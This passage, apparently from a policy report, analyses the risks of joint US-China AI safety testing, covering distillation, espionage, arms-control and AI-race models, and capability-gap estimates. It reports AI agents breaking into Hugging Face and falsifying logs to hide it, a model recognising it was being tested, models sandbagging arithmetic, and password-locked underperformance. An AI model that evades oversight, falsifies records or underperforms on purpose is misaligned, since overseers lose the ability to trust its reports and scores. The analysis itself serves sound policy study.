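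On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign, involving more than 15,000 users, to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and had traced a core group of the users to people linked to Moonshot. A later report that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained on GPT-6 Astra's outputs relies on anonymous sources.

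None of the accusers has published server logs or account records that outsiders could check. Two companies separately describe mass querying through disguised accounts, so it probably happened. It is far less certain how much of Kimi K3's ability came from this querying, because similar answers don't prove that one model learned from another.

If the accusations are true, a Chinese developer can already collect millions of answers without permission and buy logs of other people's conversations, so a few thousand more answers from a joint test would hardly matter. But the companies are making such collection harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. As ordinary accounts yield less data, a tester's account becomes more valuable, because the model's developer has exempted it from some filters. It may also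 give access to a model that nobody can buy yet.

In the American half of the o1 cyber test, the model attempted 40 challenges ten times each, with at most 100 messages per attempt, so the test produced at most 40,000 messages. That is about 1% of the interactions Anthropic linked to Moonshot, if the two units are roughly equivalent. A small amount of good material can still help. Zhuo and colleagues improved smaller models' hacking scores with only 486 successful runs by stronger ones. o1 succeeded in about 34.5% of its attempts, or 138 runs, so a tester that kept the transcripts from three or four such exercises would have a similar amount. A leading Chinese laboratory would gain less from them than a weak one, as it does from shared tasks. The host state could not tell whether the institute had passed the transcripts on, and if the American agencies are right about "government awareness",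 it would assume that the institute had.

### Backdoors, escaped agents and recruits

Both sides need software for a test, and either could hide something in it. Code that the tester installs near the model might copy files from the developer's network, and code that the developer supplies might copy files from the tester's. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification software in the open, with rewards for finding flaws, to raise the chance that someone notices hidden code. The same precaution would suit testing software.

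The developer can also cheat without any backdoor. It knows which accounts belong to the tester, so it could connect them to a weaker or better-behaved model than the one it plans to release, and the tester would have trouble noticing. Even if the developer is honest, the findings might not hold for an updated version of the model, as US AISI and UK AISI warned about their tests of o1.

Misuse of access is a particular problem in cyber tests. In the o1 exercise, the evaluators ran the model as an agent. It chose commands, and their own software carried them out in an isolated environment. A developer watching from its servers would see only the commands and the replies. If a hostile tester connected the agent to a real company's network instead of a simulated one, the traffic might look much the same, and the developer would be supplying the attacker with a model that lacked its usual safeguards.

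An agent might also reach a real network without anyone intending it. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If an American model did this from inside a Chinese testing institute, Chinese officials might suspect an attack, and American officials might suspect that the institute had let the agent out on purpose. The two governments would need their incident channel working before starting such a test.

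Each side can also use joint work to identify people to recruit as spies. An access list names the few people who know how a laboratory's model behaves without its safeguards or how an institute tests for weapons, and weeks of meetings show who is unhappy or short of money. No public case of spying involves a joint AI test, but employees can steal secrets without one. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI secrets while secretly working with companies in China, and a jury later convicted him. A joint test would add some risk to what laboratories already face from their own employees.

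### What nuclear scientists learned from each other

The United States and the Soviet Union took a bigger risk in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it, and American officials doubted that distant earthquake sensors could show whether the Soviets were complying. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test in August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan for one in September.

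The Americans favoured measuring the blast with an electrical cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the crushing showed how powerful the explosion was. The Soviets preferred distant sensors. Scientists could check one method against the other by using both on the same explosions. Each side also saw the other's drilling, instruments and rock, all of which affect how a test looks from far away.

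Like a model's transcripts, the cable could reveal more than the one number both sides had agreed to share. Electrical signals from the bomb might have shown something about its design, so the verification rules that the two countries signed in 1990 provided for equipment to block them. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet scientists and later became Russia's atomic energy minister, thought the most important result was that the two groups had got to know each other. A counterintelligence officer would consider that a danger. After the Soviet Union collapsed, these relationships helped the two countries' laboratories work together to protect Russian nuclear material.

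American weapons laboratories tried something similar with China in the mid-1990s. They worked with partners including the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, on protecting nuclear material, controlling exports and verifying agreements. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated methods of guarding nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

The Cox Report, published in May 1999 by a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox, led to the end of the programme. It said China had stolen design information on seven American warheads, including the modern W-88, and that Chinese scientists had used contacts between laboratories to learn how Americans solved problems in weapon design. China denied it. A month earlier, a more cautious assessment by American intelligence agencies had concluded that China had obtained classified information by spying and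 that this had probably speeded up its weapons work. But China had also learned from publications, conferences, conversations with scientists and its own research, and the agencies could not say how much each had contributed.

Scholars at Stanford reviewed the Cox Report later in 1999 and found factual errors and conclusions that the evidence did not support. The Chinese document behind the W-88 allegation dated from 1988, several years before the laboratory exchanges began, which weakens the case for blaming the exchanges. The best-known suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, was never charged with spying and pleaded guilty only to mishandling classified data. Contact did cause at least one leak, however. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at the American weapons laboratories, admitted in 1997 that he had given Chinese scientists classified information about nuclear weapons research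 during a visit in 1985.

Information flowed the other way too. Danny Stillman, who had run intelligence work at Los Alamos, visited China's weapons laboratories and its test site at Lop Nur during the 1990s. He learned enough to write a book, but the American government refused to let him publish parts of it.

It would be just as hard to assign blame in an AI exchange. If a Chinese model improved sharply a few months after a joint test, critics could say the test was the cause, and nobody could separate its effect from those of distillation, published papers and the developer's own work. The exchange could then end as the laboratory programme did, even if it had leaked nothing.

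### When proof reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, examine why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons even though arms races are expensive for both sides. A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere, so fear of secret cheating can't be the full explanation. But those inspectors would also see things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. An agreement needs enough openness to catch cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

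In their model, state A monitors state B, which might arm in secret. Let τ be the chance that A detects an attempt to arm in any one period. B will not cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

Here k is the cost of trying to arm, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within the period, W is B's expected payoff after arming, and P is what B gets if A catches it and the agreement collapses. S is the value the agreement saves by preventing conflict, and δ, a number just below 1, discounts the future. The left side is what B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what it stands to gain. Better monitoring raises τ, which makes the condition easier to meet.

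The second condition makes openness safe:

1 + δA(τ) − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A(τ) is what A could expect from a conflict after its inspectors had worked in B at openness level τ, and V is what B can expect if there is no agreement. The right side is the total value of lasting peace. As the inspectors learn more, A(τ) grows, until the two sides' alternatives to the agreement are together worth more than peace.

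This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the conditions interact. Let δ be 0.9, so that lasting peace is worth 10. A conflict would give A 5 and B 3, but B would get 8 if it managed to arm. Each attempt costs 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success. Suppose openness shifts value in a conflict from B to A in proportion to τ.

| Value that complete openness (τ = 1) would shift to A in a conflict | Lowest τ that deters cheating | Highest τ that is safe | Can they agree? |
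|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | No limit | Yes |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.56 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.28 | No |

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several historical cases. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships because spies could see them being built. They did not limit aircraft, because only inspections could distinguish military production from civilian, and Britain resisted such inspections for fear of exposing how weak its forces were. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The inspections would have shown how his bodyguards protected him while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly placed agents on earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A laboratory that refuses to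 let a rival's evaluators in may likewise be guarding trade secrets, and the rival may conclude that the laboratory is hiding a dangerous model.

Some scholars think political willingness comes before the question of inspection. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* starts from the point that how two sides prove compliance matters only once both are open to a deal. Vaynman's later work also gives politics a larger role. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, leadership changes and unrest can make rivals more willing to agree. In the historical cases, it is hard to tell whether politics or the risks of inspection prevented a deal, because a government that doesn't want an agreement has reason to say that inspections are too dangerous.

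How well the theory fits AI depends on what the two governments want to prove. If they only exchange testing practices, neither has agreed to a limit, so there is no cheating to detect and each can show as little as it likes. The conflict between proof and secrecy appears only if they agree to a limit, such as never releasing a model that can help build a biological weapon, and each wants to check that the other is keeping to it.

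AI has the features that Coe and Vaynman associate with the failure of arms control. They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons because ships are large and easy to distinguish from civilian vessels. A model that writes commercial software may also be able to find flaws in an enemy's network, and it sits on servers beside a company's other secrets.

Two assumptions in Coe and Vaynman's theory also fail in a joint AI test, and both failures make agreement harder. The first is that monitoring gives the monitored state no useful information about the monitor. The test questions do give it useful information, so the tester needs a safety condition of its own. The second is that enough access would make detection certain. Even with unlimited access to a model, evaluators can fail to draw out a skill that it has. τ may therefore have a ceiling, which may be below the level that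 deters cheating.

American evaluators can examine China's open-weight models without asking permission, but not the models that Chinese laboratories keep private. The leading American models are closed, so the American side would have to open up more in a joint test. This reverses the Cold War situation, when the United States was the more open society and pressed a secretive rival to admit inspectors.

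The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on how much openness to accept for one class of missile. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, but then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, it proposed placing inspectors at a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. Both sides signed the treaty in 1987, knowing that some violations might go undetected.

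## What happens when rivals learn how capable each other's models are

Each government would treat the scores from a joint test of AI models as evidence of who is ahead. Both already have plenty of such evidence, because they can examine many of each other's models without asking. The effect of sharing scores therefore depends on what they still don't know, and on whether learning the true gap in capability makes a state more or less careful.

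### What each side can already see

American evaluators can run the same tests on China's open-weight models as on American ones. The main official tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

To get a figure in months, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

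p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimated model abilities and task difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of solving a task, V4 should have about a 24% chance and GPT-5.5 about 82%. V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

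DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On PortBench, a private test built by CAISI in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a mathematics contest, V4 scored 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as conceding a lag of about three to six months, a more modest claim than its figures implied.

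CAISI found a similar mismatch in July with GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI also found that it matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cyberattacks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyberattacks, the skill that worries security officials most.

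Other organisations have also estimated the gap. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) comparison of leading Chinese open-weight models with closed frontier models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives the newest estimates, from the research group Epoch AI and from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and warns that the gap could widen to nine months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily, expresses the gap as a percentage.

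| Estimate by | Date in 2026 | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, of V4 Pro | Spring | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, of V4 Pro | May | About 8 months |
| CAISI, of GLM-5.2 | July | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI, reported by NDTV | July | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| China Daily | October | About 3% |
| Epoch AI, reported by Ahmed | November | 6 to 7 months |
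| Mozilla, reported by Ahmed | November | 3 to 6 months |

Estimates of the gap in months overlap a good deal, but analysts disagree about whether it is growing. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, UK AISI found that the gap was narrowing, CAISI found that it was widening, and an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. A percentage is even less informative unless the reader knows which tests went into it. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 1.4 points on a mathematics contest that both had nearly mastered, and by 36 points on PortBench.

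### What a shared test would add

All these estimates compare models that developers have already announced, so they leave out any that laboratories are still holding back. The gap between release dates can therefore differ from the gap between laboratories. Suppose an American developer releases a model four months after finishing it. Seven months after that release, a Chinese developer releases an equally good model that it finished a month earlier. The releases are seven months apart, but the American developer finished its model ten months before the Chinese developer did. A joint test before release could reveal this difference.

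It could also reveal how strong a model is without its safeguards, though only China lacks this information now. When CAISI compares models, American developers let it test versions without the external filters that block dangerous requests from ordinary customers. A Chinese institute has no such arrangement, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, but it can read what CAISI publishes. In July the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control about 20 times on average, and K3 never did.

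That report assessed a Chinese model, but it also showed Chinese officials how well American models attack networks when the filters are off. Washington has therefore already chosen to disclose much of the capability information that a careful negotiator would worry about revealing. The two institutes learned less than they wanted about K3 because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of tests. They published their results four days before Moonshot was due to release the model's parameters.

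A shared evaluation would therefore add little to what is known about Chinese open-weight models and a great deal to what is known about unreleased American ones. China would benefit most from learning how much more capable American companies' internal models are than the ones they sell. The United States would benefit most from learning how capable China's closed models are, including some of Alibaba's largest.

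### A race between two teams

Formal analysis gives several answers to whether it is safer for competitors to know how capable each other's models are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

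A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ sets how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting. If µ is small, a team can make up for almost any weakness by dropping its precautions.

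Armstrong and colleagues found a Nash equilibrium for each of three situations. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The example here has two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses

s = µ / (en), or 1 if that is larger than 1

In the example, s = 2/2 = 1. A team that cut its precautions by a tiny amount ε would raise its chance of winning by ε/2, but it would also add ε to the chance of disaster in the half of cases it would win anyway. The gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.

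If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, it chooses

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1), again at most 1

which is x/2 in the example. A strong team will probably win anyway and can afford to be careful, whereas a weak one gambles.

If both teams know both capabilities, only the leader's advantage Δ matters. To overtake a leader with precautions s, the follower must drop its own precautions below s − Δ, so it can expect slightly less than s − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore gives up unless s − Δ is larger than (1 − e)s, and the safest the leader can be without tempting the follower into a race is

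s = Δ / e, at most 1

The table gives the chance of disaster for two pairs of teams and then the average over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The averages in the last two columns come from the paper's formulas, which in this range of µ are

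private: (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) = 4/12 = 1/3

public: 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) = 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12

When teams know how capable each other's models are, the danger disappears if their capabilities are far apart but becomes much worse if they are close. On average, this knowledge increases the danger here, because two teams can be close at any level of capability. Without it, a team takes large risks only if its own capability is low, and such a team wins only if its rival's capability is low too.

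Armstrong and colleagues called this result "The curse of too much information", but it depends on how hostile the teams are. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5 and µ to 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's, so openness reduces the risk. At that level of enmity, openness helps until µ reaches about 1.67, and above that it increases the risk again. The risk is always lowest when neither team knows any capability, even its own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to that situation because nobody knew how hard the problem was, but developers now measure their models constantly.

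### When luck decides part of the race

In that model the higher score wins every time. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up, with two states as the competitors, but let the weaker one win sometimes. If k is a state's capability minus its precautions, state i beats state j with probability

exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

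The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance leads to victory. At m = 0, luck alone decides the winner, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one. If two states are level and one cuts its precautions by 0.2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when m is 1, to 77% when m is 6 and to 98% when m is 20. The added danger of disaster is the same in each case, so cutting precautions makes sense only in a decisive race.

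Whether openness makes the race safer depends on how much luck affects the outcome. In a fairly hostile race (µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9), public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. At every m, public knowledge leads some states to discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and drop their precautions. When luck plays a large part, close competitors gain less from recklessness, so the calming effect is stronger.

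Whether openness about AI is dangerous therefore depends heavily on how decisive people think the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology is a further version of an existing one and researchers can predict what extra effort will achieve. Improving a model by training it with more computing power fits that description. A small lead could also grow if AI systems speed up the building of their successors, and CFR suggests that American companies' use of AI in development may already be widening the gap. On the other hand, Chinese developers keep coming within a few months of the frontier with far fewer chips than their competitors, which suggests that being first by a few months does not decide much.

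States' beliefs about whether the race is decisive may matter more than the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues raise the possibility, which they do not model, that a state could cut corners on safety merely because it thinks its rival regards the race as decisive. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress adds to the risk.

Both models share assumptions that fit AI less well. In them, precautions always reduce performance, but a method like RLHF made AI models more useful. Capabilities are fixed from the start, and the competitors can't make agreements. Knowledge of capabilities is either complete or absent, whereas real governments have rough estimates that a joint test might sharpen.

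In one extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that the loser can cause a disaster too. This suits AI better, since the country that comes second will also run dangerous systems. Total danger rises with the share that comes from the loser, whatever the states know about each other. This is because each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, and because the loser, probably the weaker state, has usually been less careful.

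### Wide and narrow gaps

**A leader learns that the gap is wide.** In both models, a leader that knows it is far ahead can take full precautions, because nobody can catch it by cheating on safety. Albert Einstein's later view of the atomic bomb lends this some historical support. He had urged the American government to study the bomb, but later wrote that he would have done nothing for it had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

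But a wide lead does not always make the leader more careful. During the missile race of the late 1950s, the United States believed it was far behind. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, yet by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this race to show the danger of private information, but the continued American buildup after 1961 fits their theory badly.

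Learning that China is behind in AI might not slow anyone down, because when several teams compete and know each other's strength, the leader's precautions depend on its gap to the team in second place. For OpenAI, that team is more likely to be Anthropic or Google than a Chinese company.

**A leader learns that the gap is narrow.** This happened to the United States in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Until then, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. K3 then beat the best public American models in one ranking of coding ability. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued against slowing the United States down with excessive regulation, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes fresh threats against China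 from the administration. Cyber tests published a week after the release showed K3 well behind, but the argument was already under way.

Something similar happened after the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme, but he did after the launch, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later. A leading state can also attack its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state watches a weaker one arm, and the risk of a preventive war depends mainly on how soon the strong state expects the weaker one to finish arming.

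The same fact can also lead to a calming response. A leading country that can't count on staying ahead also can't count on keeping a dangerous capability to itself, so it has more reason to care whether the other country's models have good safeguards. Trump and Xi agreed on the SI Dialogue about ten weeks after K3 appeared. Talks had begun in May, before K3, so K3 can't have caused them, but it didn't stop them.

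**A follower that learns it is far behind** may decide that racing is pointless. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states such as Argentina and Brazil gave up weapons they had the technical ability to build and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts similar restraint from a weak laggard.

North Korea drew the opposite conclusion, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to its extreme hostility. A state that believes it is behind can also start a crash programme, as the United States did in the missile race. In AI, a follower also has cheaper options. It can distil the leader's models on a larger scale or skip tests that delay its releases, and it might be more eager to do either after proof that the leader has a much better unreleased model.

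**A follower learns that it is close.** In both models, this is the most dangerous case. In the limit where the better performer always wins, the leader's precautions are Δ/η and the follower's are (1 − η)Δ/η, where Δ is the gap between them and η is enmity. With η = 0.9 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.22 and the follower about 0.02. So a follower that knows it is close takes hardly any care, and the leader takes little more. Chris McGuire expressed the same worry in terms of diplomacy, that China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

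A close follower has less to fear, however, and can negotiate as an equal. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of missiles. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact that exchanges knowledge for restraint. In its analysis, when the rewards of racing are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow. By that reasoning, the gap of a few months between the two countries in AI might be right for a bargain or too narrow for one.

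A joint test can't reassure the leader that it is far ahead without also showing the follower that it is far behind, because both sides see the same score. Each side's reaction will also depend on what it believed before. A measured US lead of six months would be good news for an American official who had read the three-month estimates and bad news for one who had trusted CAISI's estimate of eight.

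Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases can't confirm it. They support only the weaker claim that the same news has led states to act in opposite ways.

Governments could instead tell each other about precautions. Sheehan argues that without any information about the other side's testing and guardrails, leaders in both countries will assume they are in a reckless race. He does not expect officials to believe each other's promises, but he thinks they can tell from a long conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, which is useful evidence even without trust. The race models leave out this kind of evidence because each side in them infers the other's precautions from its capability. A government could learn that its rival tests models for biological weapons risks without learning how well those models did on the tests.

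### Reasons to report the wrong score

The models assume that any information about capability is true. A government reporting on its own AI systems might have reasons to overstate or understate what they can do.

A state can exaggerate its capabilities to discourage a rival or win concessions. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would think it was beaten and give way on foreign policy. American planners couldn't check the claim, and their own Air Force also overestimated Soviet missile numbers, so they built missiles as fast as they could. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that an honest and verifiable Soviet disclosure might have prevented that race. Companies also exaggerate for commercial reasons, and a developer can do so without stating anything false by choosing its most flattering benchmarks.

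A state that understates its capabilities can keep a rival from reacting. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without public tests, and its secrecy avoided both a regional arms race and a strong international response. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Meirowitz and Sartori, who argue that states keep their capabilities private to get better bargains, even when this makes war more likely. A Chinese developer has a particular reason to look weak, since good results have brought threats from Washington and might bring tighter limits on chips. A country in the lead might play down its best model to avoid provoking its rival to speed up, or because its military wants to use the model's capabilities. Either side would also look safer if its model scored low on a test for dangerous capabilities.

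The tester may have motives too. An official who opposes regulation gains if the reported gap is narrow, while one who wants credit for chip controls gains if it is wide. The Decoder remarked that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results, which rules out one kind of bias but not bias in designing the set. Selective publication is harder to rule out. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports that the government had blocked CAISI from publishing some of its assessments. He also complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda in Chinese models, which it had still measured when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. If China received American scores through such a body, it would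 have reason to doubt that it had received all of them.

It is much easier to fake a low score than a high one. A weak model can't solve difficult problems that it has never seen, so if the tester writes fresh problems and controls the conditions, a high score is believable. A low score may mean that the model is weak, or that its owner supplied an inferior version, trained it to fail or withheld the methods that bring out its best. Suppose the tester thinks at first that the rival's model is equally likely to be strong or weak. A weak model always gets a low score, and a strong one gets a low score with probability h, because its owner hides what it can do. After a low score, the chance that the model is strong is

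h / (1 + h)

If h is zero, the tester can rule out a strong model. If h is 0.2, the chance that the model is strong is 17%. If h is 1, the chance is still 50%, so the tester has learned nothing from the test.

A joint test can therefore give reliable evidence that a model is capable, but not that it is weak. A high score from the follower proves that it is close to the leader, which is the most dangerous thing for both to know in a decisive race. A low score would reassure the leader, but the leader has little reason to believe it because the follower could have faked it. Only the leader's own high score is both believable and, if the theory is right, sometimes calming, because it may persuade the follower to stop racing. An agreement to report only whether a model passes a threshold would disclose less, but a government could fake a reassuring answer just as easily.

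### Models that behave differently under test

A score can also mislead when both governments are honest. A model that recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, may look safer in a joint evaluation than it is in use, and its developer may not know this.

Models can hide ability as well as bad behaviour. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave several models arithmetic questions along with documents saying that a high score would lead the developer to remove the skill. Some, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered worse than they could have. The setting was artificial, so the result shows only that models can underperform when they have a reason. Nobody has shown that a model did so in a government's test. The same year Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that a developer can train a model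 to fail questions about dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contains a password. An outside tester would see the same failure whether the model chose it or its owner trained it to fail, so an innocent developer could be accused of cheating.

These problems affect some scores more than others. A high capability score keeps its value because a model has no obvious way to fake success at a hard programming task. A low score on a dangerous skill loses value because deliberate underperformance adds to h even if the government hides nothing. Good results on tests of behaviour lose the most value, since a model that recognises the test needs no special skill to behave well during it. Unfortunately, the last two are the results that each government would most like to believe about the other.

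If a test understates a model's capabilities, evaluators who have the model's parameters can partly correct the result by retraining it to bring out hidden capabilities, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. A rival that can reach a closed model only through its developer's servers can't do this unless the developer allows retraining there. American evaluators may therefore learn more by testing a Chinese open-weight model themselves than Chinese evaluators could learn from a shared score for a closed American model.

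## Ways to exchange safety work and hold the rest back

An exchange leaks less if negotiators pick a subject that involves few secrets, or arrange the exchange so that each state keeps its secrets to itself. On the choice of subject, Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of technical work against their four risks of cooperating with a rival. The table gives their ratings and the main reason for each.

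| Area | Advances the global frontier | Improves the rival's position | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system and does not improve the system | Minimal: the parties can limit it to properties they all know | Minimal to moderate: work on hardware may require sensitive details | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor and fake compliance |
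| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: they can stick to what all parties know | Minimal: negotiators can avoid security topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states have bent standards to their own ends |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: shared tools could help capability research a little | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use them too, but partners might notice | Moderate: building on national systems may reveal how they work | Moderate: a partner could misuse computing power or tamper with the system |
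| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: elicitation helps, but far less than dedicated capability work | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn elicitation techniques | Moderate: biology and cyber tests need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: benchmarks offer little opening, access to a model offers more |

Verification and protocols seem easier to cooperate on because both start from what the parties already know. Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model doesn't improve the model, and a protocol is mostly accepted practice written down. A government will also trust a verification tool more if its own engineers helped build it.

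The ratings are less convincing as a ranking of whole areas. Evaluations do only slightly worse than verification, and both areas include safe and dangerous topics. Sharing statistical methods for testing reveals almost nothing, whereas engineers who jointly designed a monitoring device for AI chips might have to explain how the chips work. Bucknall and colleagues raise this worry and reply that some proposed devices would work with any chip, so nobody would have to describe a particular one. But such devices would not limit what an inspector sees inside a data centre.

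The ratings also leave out capability disclosure, which matters most for verification. Suppose a Chinese company says its unreleased model matches the best American one, and American officials doubt it. An audit could prove the claim without revealing how to build the model, but two rivals who know they are close may both take more risks. Bucknall and colleagues would limit verification to properties that all parties know in advance, though there would be little reason to verify a claim everyone already believed.

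Protocols deserve their low risk ratings only if they stay general. A protocol that requires testing every model before release reveals nothing sensitive, but one that lists the minimum elicitation methods to use shares those methods. Protocols also carry some commercial risk. World Trade Organization rules tell countries to use international standards, and Bucknall and colleagues note that Chinese officials can use this to justify imposing on foreign companies in China standards that Chinese firms had pushed through an international body, though they call such cases the exception.

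### Talking about practice

The least technical design is what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would improve its own safeguards for its own reasons, and their officials would meet to warn each other about new threats and compare ways of detecting dangerous capabilities. Experts outside government would handle the less sensitive subjects. The two sides would share general practice, and each would learn more about what the other is doing. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus, and accepts that his approach may be too modest if the technology advances quickly.

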